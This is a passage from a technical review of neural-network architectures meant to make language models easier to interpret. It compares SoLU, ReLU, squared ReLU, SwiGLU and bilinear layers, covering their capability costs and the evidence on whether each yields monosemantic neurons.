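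Later researchers used SoLU models because the neurons in them seemed easier to describe. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a six-layer SoLU model to test an automatic method for describing neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* found that changing a model's activation function could improve the scores of automated descriptions. However, standard neurons may be more useful than a 35% rating suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

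### How superposition may return through the LayerNorm

Elhage and colleagues added the LayerNorm because they thought the scale of SoLU's outputs could make training harder. They later came to believe it also helped in a less desirable way.

Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its mean and standard deviation by the same number, so LayerNorm's output doesn't change, apart from a tiny effect from the constant that prevents division by zero.

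SoLU contains such a multiplication. The softmax divides exp(*x*) by the sum of the exponentials over all neurons, and for a given token this sum is one number that all the neurons share. The LayerNorm cancels it:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x))=\text{LN}\!\left(\frac{x\odot e^{x}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}\right)=\text{LN}(x\odot e^{x})$$

A model with SoLU and the LayerNorm thus computes the same thing as one with the simpler activation *x* · exp(*x*) and the LayerNorm. The division that shrank (2, 2, 2, 2) so much no longer affects the model's predictions, only the numbers between SoLU and the LayerNorm, which are the ones the raters looked at.

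For example, suppose feature A uses only the first neuron, and feature B uses both the first and third neurons.

| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| B | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| A and B | (5, 0, 1, 0) | (4.85, 0, 0.02, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

When B occurs alone, its vector after SoLU is only about a seventh as long as A's, but the LayerNorm then rescales both vectors to a length of 2. When A and B occur together, A dominates and B almost disappears. The network can still use B on the many tokens where A is absent, even though the two share a neuron. Someone who looked only at the values after SoLU would see a first neuron that responds strongly to A, with some faint activity that seems safe to ignore.

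Elhage and colleagues propose that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features in the first tier have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Features in the second tier are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active.

To check this, they looked at text on which a neuron fired at various strengths, before and after the LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of the authors sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this pattern. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, as one would expect if the LayerNorm amplifies hidden features. However, the author sorted examples for only one neuron, and knew which came from before the LayerNorm and which from after.

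Outside tests have been small and do not settle the question. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, later released small SoLU and GELU models for other researchers to study. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, Nanda (2023) suggested looking for neurons with low activation before the LayerNorm but a large effect on the output after it. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) tried this on a one-layer model at a hackathon and reported the results in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. They set the weakest tenth of the activations to zero after the LayerNorm, recorded how the loss changed, and found no distinct group of weak neurons with large effects. They also looked at tokens where the layer as a whole mattered but no single neuron stood out, and the LayerNorm did not amplify these tokens more than random ones. They describe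 the work as quick and unchecked and regard the question as unresolved. Their first test would miss a feature spread so thinly that no single neuron had much effect.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for hidden costs of SoLU by connecting the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, with only a trained linear map between them, and measuring the combined model's loss. They used Nanda's three-layer and four-layer models (9 to 13 million parameters). At every layer they tried, feeding a SoLU model's early layers into a GELU model gave a higher loss than the reverse. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much its layers can represent, in a way that tests on ordinary tasks do not reveal. However, the two combinations also differ in their late layers, and SoLU models were easier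 to connect to in general, which could explain the result instead. Two SoLU models fitted together better than two GELU models did.

The hidden features also weaken the evidence from the blinded ratings, which covered only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least once researchers optimize for clean strong activations. SoLU produces these by pushing whatever does not fit a neuron's main feature into the weak activations. The team concluded that rating only strong activations is probably a poor guide for designing architectures.

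The rise from 35% to 60% therefore measures how often a neuron has a recognizable main feature, not how often that feature is the only one. A SoLU model may still help an analyst find examples of features, and Elhage and colleagues considered SoLU an improvement on balance. But it could be worse than GELU for an analyst who needs a complete account of a layer, because the remaining features are harder to see.

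### Why sparse activations can still leave polysemantic neurons

Enforcing sparsity more strictly would remove the weak activations that can still carry features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the same team, reports training models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. Features cannot overlap across neurons in such a layer, so superposition is impossible. But the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable, and some responded to several unrelated features.

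Their explanation concerns the loss function. For example, text might have four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each determine the next token. The model might have a single neuron that can only be on or off.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time. For the rest of the text it only narrows the next token to three options, and the loss is ln 3, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on both A and B, the model always narrows the next token to two options, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

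In this setup, the neuron lowers the loss by

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

where *p* is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. This quantity is largest when the neuron fires half the time. With a hundred equally common features, a neuron that represents one of them lowers the loss by only 0.06 nats, while one that fires on fifty of them lowers it by 0.69. The advantage of mixing features is therefore greatest when features are rare, as most features of language are. If A alone made up half the text, a neuron that fired only on A would be the best choice.

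The result also depends on using cross-entropy. If the model instead had to output a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for the others, and training minimized the squared error, both neurons would do equally well:

| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Bricken and colleagues concluded that training on cross-entropy generally favors representing many features in polysemantic neurons over fewer features cleanly. They no longer believed that architectural changes could produce fully monosemantic language models, even with a large loss of capability, and turned to sparse autoencoders. Their argument about cross-entropy does not apply to autoencoders, which are trained mainly to minimize squared error.

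The argument is strongest when neurons are scarce. In the example, four neurons that fire one at a time could represent one feature each, and the loss would be zero. A real language model probably has far more features than any layer has neurons, so some neurons would still mix features. But a much wider layer might have much less mixing, and Bricken and colleagues argue only against completely monosemantic models.

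### Cleaner toy models at the same loss

Two members of that team had helped produce a more encouraging result a year earlier. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data in which they knew all the features. The main task had 512 features, each present in one example out of 64, so each example contained about eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the originals. The network had one layer of neurons, usually 1,024 with ReLU activations.

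A neuron counted as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when all the features were presented one at a time. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. With the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron and five had two.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron from firing until its input is fairly strong, which filters out faint signals from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1, low enough that no neuron fired, and then let the biases drift slowly toward zero until the neurons began to learn. Networks trained this way were mostly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was about the same as before. The method also worked with GELU, although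 it was more sensitive to the starting bias. With SoLU, the networks behaved so differently that the researchers stopped without a clear result.

Avoiding a capability cost partly depended on having enough neurons. With more than 512 neurons, the cleaner networks had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones, but with 256 to 512 neurons their loss was slightly higher. Extra neurons require extra compute, which the researchers tried to save by leaving out some of the connections between layers. Even modest cuts raised the loss so much that dense networks were better for the same compute. Even the cleanest networks kept about 65 neurons that responded to most features. These were fairly harmless because together they made a small, nearly linear correction to every output.

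These results do not contradict Bricken and colleagues, because the toy networks were trained on squared error. The results show that training can reach solutions with the same loss that differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret, and that which one it reaches can depend on something as simple as the starting biases. They do not show whether this also happens with cross-entropy. Nanda listed a toy model with cross-entropy loss among the problems for others to work on, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, still calls it unsettled whether monosemanticity helps or harms performance.

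*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) provides some direct evidence from small, five-layer language models trained on simple children's stories with the usual cross-entropy loss. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, 32 times the width of its residual stream. For each token, it keeps the eight largest activations in each MLP layer and sets the others to exactly zero. Unlike SoLU, this leaves no weak activity in the other neurons for a later step to amplify.

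A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and then used them to judge whether each neuron would fire on new text. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a standard model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A standard model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 67%, so width alone does not explain the gain. The test again favored strong firings, because the researchers chose examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired. They also inspected 20 random neurons at several levels of activation, and each responded to a specific concept, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

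This is evidence that sparse activations can produce interpretable neurons in a model trained on cross-entropy. But children's stories contain far fewer features than general text, which makes it easier to give each feature a neuron. The model also needed eight times as many neurons as the standard model with the same loss. It must compute the input to every neuron before selecting the eight largest, and this step alone takes four times as much arithmetic as the standard model's whole MLP layer. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts designs could reduce this arithmetic, but they did not train such a model.

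## ReLU and squared ReLU in place of GELU and SwiGLU

ReLU produces exact zeros without the selection step that Korznikov and colleagues' model needed. Replacing GELU with ReLU reduces capability only a little. Replacing SwiGLU reduces it more, mainly because a plain ReLU layer has no gate. Squared ReLU, which outputs max(0, *z*)², recovers much of that loss, and NVIDIA uses it in models of up to 550 billion parameters. There is far less evidence on how much easier these models are to interpret.

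### What exact zeros give an analyst

For a given token, let *A* be the set of neurons whose input is positive. A ReLU layer then computes

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i\in A}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,u_i+b_2$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the input weights and bias of neuron *i*, and $u_i$ is the vector it writes to the residual stream. If one earlier component adds 3 to an active neuron's input and another adds 2, the output is 5, and the analyst can credit 3 to the first and 2 to the second. The output is never negative, so a neuron can push the stream along $u_i$ but never against it.

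This accounting works only while *A* stays the same. Removing a component may change *A* by switching some neurons on or off, and the normalization step before the layer still makes each contribution depend on the others.

Squared ReLU keeps the zeros and the single sign but not the linearity. With the same inputs of 3 and 2, the neuron outputs 25. The first component alone would have produced 9 and the second 4, and the other 12 comes from their interaction. An analyst therefore has to keep track of pairs of contributions, as in a bilinear layer. A third option is ReGLU, which is SwiGLU with ReLU in place of Swish:

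$$\text{MLP}_{\text{ReGLU}}(x)=\big(\max(0,\,xW)\otimes xV\big)W_2$$

It also has exact zeros, but an active neuron can push in either direction, because its second factor can be negative.

A large model can have many active neurons even when most are zero. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 2 has 28 MLP layers of 20,480 neurons each. If 90% of them were zero on some token, an analyst would have about 57,000 active neurons to explain.

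Many neurons can also stay inactive throughout a passage. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) studied OPT-6.7B, a model trained with ReLU in which about 97% of MLP activations are zero. About half the neurons never fired over the first 150 tokens of a text. If every neuron fired independently on 3% of tokens, only about 1% would never fire in 150 tokens. Neurons evidently fire in groups that depend on the text, so an analyst studying one passage can ignore about half of them without approximation.

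### Four sign combinations in a SwiGLU neuron

A SwiGLU neuron multiplies Swish(*g*) by *h*, where *g* is its gate input and *h* its second input. Each input can be positive or negative, which gives four sign combinations, and the neuron may do something different in each. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that displays the four cases separately. They ran OLMo-7B, an open language model, on about 20 million tokens and saved the 16 strongest examples of each case for every neuron.

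One of their examples is a neuron in the last layer whose output vector closely matches the word "again":

| Gate input | Second input | Effect on "again" | Share of tokens | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Raises it | Part of the remaining 15% | No obvious pattern |
| + | − | Lowers it | 67.7% | Before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| − | + | Lowers it | Part of the remaining 15% | No obvious pattern |
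| − | − | Raises it | 17.3% | Where "again" is a likely next word, as after "once" |

The neuron's two input vectors are similar, so Gerstner and Schütze expected *g* and *h* to have the same sign most of the time, but they had opposite signs on more than two thirds of tokens. The clearest pattern occurred when both were negative. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so outputs are small when the gate input is negative, and a tool that kept only the largest positive and negative outputs would have missed this pattern.

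With ReLU in the gate, this neuron would output zero in both of the bottom rows. The analyst would have two cases to study instead of four, but the model would need some other way to promote "again" after "once". The example shows that a SwiGLU neuron can have several roles, but not how common this is, since the researchers picked the neuron as an illustration.

### Early comparisons with gated layers

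Shazeer's 2020 paper compared eight MLP layers with equal parameter counts and computation. The models had an encoder and a decoder of 12 layers each and learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Narang and colleagues later retested most of the layers in their own codebase. The table gives their results for models with learned position embeddings.

| Layer | Loss, Shazeer | SuperGLUE, Shazeer | Loss, Narang and colleagues |
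|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 72.8 | 1.865 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 73.0 | 1.863 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 72.4 | – |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | 1.663 | 74.0 | 1.834 |
| Bilinear (no activation function) | 1.648 | 73.8 | – |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 73.7 | 1.832 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 74.6 | 1.806 |
| GEGLU (GELU gate) | 1.633 | 74.0 | 1.807 |

ReLU, GELU and Swish differ in loss by no more than random seeds could explain, given the standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010 that Shazeer measured in shorter runs. Smoothness alone brought no benefit here, but gating did. SwiGLU's loss was 0.041 nats below ReLU's, and ReGLU, which has exact zeros, achieved about three quarters of that improvement. In Narang and colleagues' retest, ReGLU achieved a little over half of SwiGLU's improvement. Shazeer had no explanation for why gating helps.

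ReGLU also performed slightly worse than SwiGLU in smaller experiments. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), a 30-million-parameter model trained on children's stories reached a loss of 1.332 with ReGLU and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same number of epochs. After equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) tested a variant that uses fewer weights, in which a ReLU gate also learned more slowly than a Swish gate.

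Mirzadeh and colleagues repeated the comparison of ungated functions at a larger scale, training 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens with ReLU, GELU, Swish and a function between Swish and ReLU. The models performed very similarly, and the researchers suggest that slightly longer training would close any small gap. An analyst who would otherwise train a GELU model therefore has little reason to avoid ReLU. But most current models have gated layers, for which the relevant baseline is SwiGLU.

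### Squared ReLU against SwiGLU

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) found squared ReLU by automated search. The search program started from copies of a standard transformer, randomly changed their code, and kept the variants that reached the lowest loss within a fixed training budget. After about 25,000 candidates, squaring the ReLU and adding small convolutions to attention accounted for most of the improvement. The full design needed a third of the training compute to match a standard transformer of 1.9 billion parameters, but the search doesn't show how much of this saving came from squared ReLU.

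Squared ReLU is the same as ReGLU with *W* = *V*, apart from biases, and So and colleagues think this is why it captures the benefits of gating with two weight matrices instead of three. In their tests on web text, squared ReLU did better than the gated layers, including SwiGLU.

Later comparisons were less favorable to plain ReLU. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) used the same recipe to train 1.3-billion-parameter models with four kinds of feed-forward layer. Average task accuracy was 50.5% for both SwiGLU and squared ReLU, 50.4% for ReGLU and 48.9% for plain ReLU.

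In the largest direct comparison, *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) of NVIDIA tested squared ReLU against SwiGLU in models of 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU had the lower loss, and the gap grew to about 1% of the training loss. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, and its net advantage was 15–20%. If the loss is 2 nats, a 1% gap is 0.02 nats. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, an extra 0.02 nats of loss makes a 1.5-billion-parameter model perform like a standard one 17% smaller.

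This is the best available estimate of the capability cost, but the models are unusual. They rescale their weight and activation vectors to length 1, use mixture-of-experts layers, and replace much of their attention with recurrent Mamba-2 layers. Loshchilov and Ginsburg also had limited compute and did not try to test every component thoroughly. Squared ReLU beat SwiGLU in the first of these three comparisons, tied in the second, and lost in the third. The setups differ too much to tell whether scale explains the different results.

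### Squared ReLU in NVIDIA's Nemotron models

NVIDIA has used squared ReLU in several generations of its openly released Nemotron models. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) specifies it for the MLP layers of a 12-billion-parameter model, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) for the mixture-of-experts layers of a model with 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active on each token. Loshchilov and Ginsburg describe it as part of the Nemotron 3 architecture in general. The larger models scale that architecture up:

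| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion | 25 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion |

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the newest members of the family. NVIDIA initialized them from the weights of Super and Nano and trained them to imitate larger Nemotron models.

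These models are competitive. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares its base model with four other open ones, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. Ultra scored 79% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, against 63–69% for the others, though it did worse than all four on WinoGrande, a commonsense test. A model with squared ReLU can clearly be strong at this scale. But we can't tell from these scores whether squared ReLU lowers performance, or by how much, because the models also differ in size, data and architecture. Data alone can have a large effect. When NVIDIA added synthetic questions and answers to a related model's training data, the model's score on GPQA, a science test, rose from 31% to 42%.

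NVIDIA's reports do not present squared ReLU as a way to make models easier to analyze. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* cites *Primer* for the function, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* names it without giving a reason. NVIDIA may have chosen it partly for speed. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) points out that SwiGLU's usual hidden width, 8/3 of the residual stream's width, often fits GPUs badly and slows the layer down. Developers can avoid this by choosing a nearby width, as Meta did for Llama 2, so the slowdown is only a weak reason to give up SwiGLU.

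Loshchilov and Ginsburg, who work at NVIDIA, found SwiGLU better in models with this same architecture. That NVIDIA still uses squared ReLU suggests that a developer can accept a capability loss of that size, or that the loss is smaller in NVIDIA's production recipe. Squared ReLU gives an analyst exact zeros only in the MLP layers. The Nemotron 3 models still have softmax attention and RMSNorm, and their many Mamba-2 layers add smooth activation functions.

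### Converting a trained model

Developers who already have a GELU or SwiGLU model can convert it. Mirzadeh and colleagues, at Apple, converted two 7-billion-parameter models, Falcon (which uses GELU) and Llama (SwiGLU), to make them faster to run. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Run the original model on sample text and record the inputs to the activation function. The distribution of these inputs barely changes during conversion, so the share below zero predicts how sparse the converted model will be.
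2. Replace GELU with ReLU. In a SwiGLU layer, replace only the Swish in the gate, which turns the layer into ReGLU.
3. Train the model on 30 billion tokens of web text at a fixed learning rate of 1.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, with the original recipe otherwise unchanged.
4. For more zeros, also insert a ReLU after each normalization layer. The models with this second change had 50 billion tokens of further training.

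| Model | Zeros among MLP activations | Average accuracy on nine tasks | Billion operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, original | 1% | 66.8% | 6.6 |
| Falcon, ReLU in the MLP | 94% | 65.2% | 4.1 |
| Falcon, extra ReLUs | 95% | 64.8% | 2.2 |
| Llama, original | 0% | 68.4% | 6.6 |
| Llama, ReLU in the MLP | 62% | 67.1% | 4.8 |
| Llama, extra ReLUs | 65% | 66.4% | 2.9 |

The first replacement lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points in Falcon and 1.3 in Llama. Falcon fell from 74.5% to 69.2% on last-word prediction (LAMBADA) but stayed at about 40% on the trivia questions. Llama's original HellaSwag score of 69.9% in the published table looks like a misprint. It implies a drop of almost 15 points, but the reported average fits an original score of about 56%.

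Mirzadeh and colleagues note that part of the drop may come from the further training and not from ReLU. Their comparison on MMLU's exam questions avoids this problem because all versions of each model were fine-tuned, each with a different activation function. Llama scored about 35% with ReLU, 35.1% with Swish and 35.9% with GELU. Falcon's scores were all between 26% and 28%, too close to the 25% expected from guessing to be informative.

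Llama had fewer zeros than Falcon because more of its gate inputs lie above zero. A shifted function, ReLU(*z* − 1), outputs zero for about 95% of the gate inputs, and after further training its accuracy was close to that of ordinary ReLU. This shift and the first replacement are the parts of the procedure useful to an analyst. The extra ReLUs in step 4 mainly save computation. They also discard every negative entry of the normalized stream, which adds a nonlinearity before attention and the MLP, where the normalization divisor was previously the only obstacle to analysis.

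An analyst who can treat small neuron outputs as zero may not need to convert the model. Zhang and colleagues found that most neurons in Llama 2 7B, a SwiGLU model, add very little to the residual stream. Dropping the weakest 70% of neurons for each token lowered task performance by only about 1%, and dropping 95% lowered it by more than 5%. But at 70%, the dropped outputs added up to a vector about a fifth as long as the layer's whole output, which may be too much for an analyst who wants a complete account of the layer. In Zhang and colleagues' squared ReLU model, dropping close to 90% lowered performance by less than 0.1%.

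### Dead neurons and unstable training

A ReLU neuron gets zero gradient from a token on which its output is zero, so it learns nothing from that token. If its input becomes negative on all text, it stops learning and may never recover. Such a *dead* neuron wastes parameters. Squared ReLU has the same problem, and its gradient, 2*z* for a positive input *z*, is also small when the neuron fires weakly. Raising the threshold makes dead neurons more likely.

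A developer can find dead neurons by running the model on a large sample of text and counting the neurons that never fire. The sample has to be large because a neuron for a rare feature looks dead in a small one. A neuron that fires once in a million tokens would fire about 20 times in a sample the size of GLUScope's.

NVIDIA found something similar to dead neurons in a production model. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the weights into and out of some neurons in the expert layers shrank toward zero together during training, and by the end 7% of the model's parameters had gradients of exactly zero. NVIDIA attributes this mainly to its 4-bit number format, which rounds very small values to zero. In a test on the smaller Nano architecture, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zero gradients as 16-bit training, and switching back to 16-bit returned the number to normal. However,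 a 16-bit model reached a similar number after much longer training. Dead neurons could produce much the same pattern, since weight decay would keep shrinking their weights after their gradients had vanished. The tests didn't vary the activation function, so they can't rule out that squared ReLU contributed.

Training of Nemotron 3 Ultra broke down twice. NVIDIA traced the first failure, after about 8 trillion tokens, to low precision in the gradients of the output layer. It never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion, and avoided it by lowering the learning rate early and stopping at 20 trillion tokens. Before the second failure, the residual stream in the early layers had grown sharply. There is no good reason to single out squared ReLU as the cause, because Nemotron 3 Super has the same architecture and trained stably for 25 trillion tokens. Squared ReLU could still make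 such growth worse, since doubling a neuron's input quadruples its output.

### Whether sparser activations are easier to interpret

The studies that measured how ReLU and squared ReLU affect capability focused on performance and speed and did not test whether people could interpret the neurons. For large models, no study has compared neuron interpretability at equal loss using blinded ratings or automated descriptions, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

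In the softmax linear unit models, weak activations carried features that the raters did not see. ReLU's exact zeros should reduce this problem by removing the faint activity that neurons with negative inputs would otherwise pass to later layers. A neuron can still fire weakly on one feature and strongly on another. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse neurons were easier to describe, but their limit on active neurons was far stricter than anything ReLU imposes.

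There are also reasons to expect little improvement. ReLU did not prevent superposition in the toy models that first demonstrated it, and Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron per layer could fire. In informal toy-model experiments with dozens of activation functions, similar functions sometimes produced very different amounts of superposition, and squaring the ReLU made little difference. These toy-model results are weak evidence about language models, because the networks are tiny, their features are artificial, and they do not predict text.

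Conversion seems especially unlikely to produce cleaner neurons. If the inputs to the activation function hardly change, each neuron probably still responds to the same mixture of features, with its weaker responses cut off.

Much of the missing comparison would take little compute, because Zhang and colleagues released their 1.3-billion-parameter models with ReLU, squared ReLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU, all trained with the same recipe. Researchers could score automated descriptions of neurons from each model, including on weak activations and, for the gated models, on each sign combination separately.

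## Bilinear layers and linear experts in place of the standard MLP

An MLP layer with ReLU becomes simpler to analyze only once the analyst knows which neurons are active on a given token. A *bilinear layer* has no activation function, so one description of its weights holds for every input. It performs almost as well as SwiGLU. Replacing softmax attention in a similar way seems to reduce performance slightly more, although the evidence comes from only a few training runs. A newer design, sparsely gated linear neurons, also drops the activation function and has outperformed standard layers at equal compute, but only with small compute budgets.

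### Each output as a quadratic form

A bilinear layer is SwiGLU without the Swish:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{bilinear}}(x)=D(Lx\odot Rx)$$

The matrices *L* and *R* each map the token's vector *x* to the hidden layer, and *D* maps the entry-by-entry product of the two results back to the residual stream. The layer is nonlinear, since doubling *x* quadruples the output, but each output entry is a fixed weighted sum of products of two input entries. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed using such layers so that Elhage and colleagues' method of multiplying out the weights could be applied to models with MLP layers.

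Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron multiplies $x_1+4x_2$ by $x_1$, the second multiplies $x_2$ by itself, and *D* adds the results:

$$y=x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2=x^{\top}Qx,\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The coefficient 4 is split evenly between the two off-diagonal entries, because $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same. This makes *Q* symmetric, and a symmetric matrix always has perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. Here they are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 3 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −1, so

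$$y=3\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2-\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

The output is 6 when both inputs are 1, and −2 when one is 1 and the other is −1. The second form makes this pattern easy to see. It is exact for every input, and the analyst can get it from the weights without running any data through the layer.

In a real model, the analyst first chooses a direction in the layer's output, such as the one that raises a particular token's logit. If the residual stream has 512 entries, the matrix *Q* for that direction is 512 × 512 and has up to 512 eigenvectors. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so their contributions add up, and the size of each eigenvalue indicates how much its eigenvector matters. Biases introduce linear and constant terms, which fit into the same matrix if the analyst appends a constant 1 to *x*.

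Because of the squaring, an input that matches an eigenvector has the same effect as one that matches its exact opposite, so one eigenvector can respond to two different patterns. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) reports an eigenvector for the handwritten digit 1 whose positive and negative parts matched 1s with different slants.

### Eigenvectors in image and language models

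Pearce, Dooms and colleagues developed the method further in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. They began with handwritten-digit classifiers that had a single bilinear layer. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero, and the classifier lost almost no accuracy when the team kept only a few eigenvectors per digit. Models trained from different random weights had similar top eigenvectors.

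The eigenvectors also helped predict how the models would fail. Without regularization, some eigenvectors gave large weights to pixels at the edge of the image, which real digits rarely use. The team could then build a mask of edge pixels that made the model misread other digits, without training anything or running the model.

The team also used a public challenge to find the rule behind a classifier's labels. The rule was whether an image resembled a particular "1" or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. The method does not work on the original network, so the team trained a bilinear network on the same task. Its single dominant eigenvector showed the target image.

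Language models are harder, because a layer in the middle of a deep model has no obvious output directions to choose. The team took them from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they studied a feature that fires on negations such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It needs both a negation and some other input that would normally promote negative words. A bilinear layer can check for both by multiplying them, which takes two eigenvectors with opposite signs:

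$$ab=\tfrac14(a+b)^2-\tfrac14(a-b)^2$$

If only *a* or only *b* is present, the two terms cancel. The feature's matrix came close to this pattern, with two outlying eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. An estimate of the feature's activation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual activation on tokens where it was active. The team picked this circuit as a clear example, so it does not show what a typical circuit looks like.

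They also ran a broader test on three language models with up to 335 million parameters. For most autoencoder features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on the tokens where the feature was active. That is a good start, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. The result depended on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell by only about a tenth.

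In deep models, then, the analysis depends on the autoencoder's features as well as the weights. Any faults in those features carry over to the analysis, and the features depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. The eigenvectors may also be polysemantic, because they have to be perpendicular and the model's features do not.

### Training from scratch and converting TinyLlama

In Shazeer's comparison, the bilinear layer's loss was 0.012 nats above SwiGLU's and 0.029 below ReLU's. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* reports a similar gap to SwiGLU, 0.016 nats, in the small models it also used to compare ReGLU with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% less training to match the bilinear model, but after equal training time the gap almost vanished because the bilinear layer skips the Swish and runs faster. Better GPU code for SwiGLU could remove this speed advantage.

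More training may not always close the gap. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) found that in small image classifiers, repeated passes through the same data sometimes stopped helping bilinear networks while ReLU networks kept improving. This could matter to developers with limited data.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the need to train from scratch as the practical obstacle to bilinear layers, since deployed models use gated layers with activation functions. But conversion is possible. Pearce and his co-authors converted TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, using an adjustable version of Swish:

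$$\text{Swish}_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-\beta z}}$$

With β = 1 this is the usual function. With β = 0 it is *z*/2, which is linear, so the layer becomes bilinear. The researchers either lowered β gradually during further training or set it to 0 at the start, and both approaches reached the same loss. The 2024 paper gives these results on web text:

| Model | Further training | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
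| Original | None | 2.559 |
| Original | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

When both models are trained further on a different kind of text from the original training data, the converted model is about 0.06 nats worse than the original, whose loss had stopped improving by 105 million tokens. The converted model appears better only when compared with the original before this further training, because the original has not yet adapted to the new text.

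In the later paper, the team lowered β over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The gap to a SwiGLU model with the same training was about 0.05 nats. The converted model therefore performs like a standard one about a third smaller, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. This gap is considerable, but it was still closing after the 400 million tokens, which are only about 0.01% of TinyLlama's original training. The team tried only one schedule and expects a better one to narrow the gap.

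Pearce and colleagues warn that converting a model to a bilinear one may change its knowledge and circuits unpredictably. They recommend that developers use the bilinear model itself rather than study it to learn about the original.

### Products of scores in place of softmax

The same idea works for attention. A *bilinear attention* head has two sets of queries and keys, and it multiplies their scores instead of applying a softmax:

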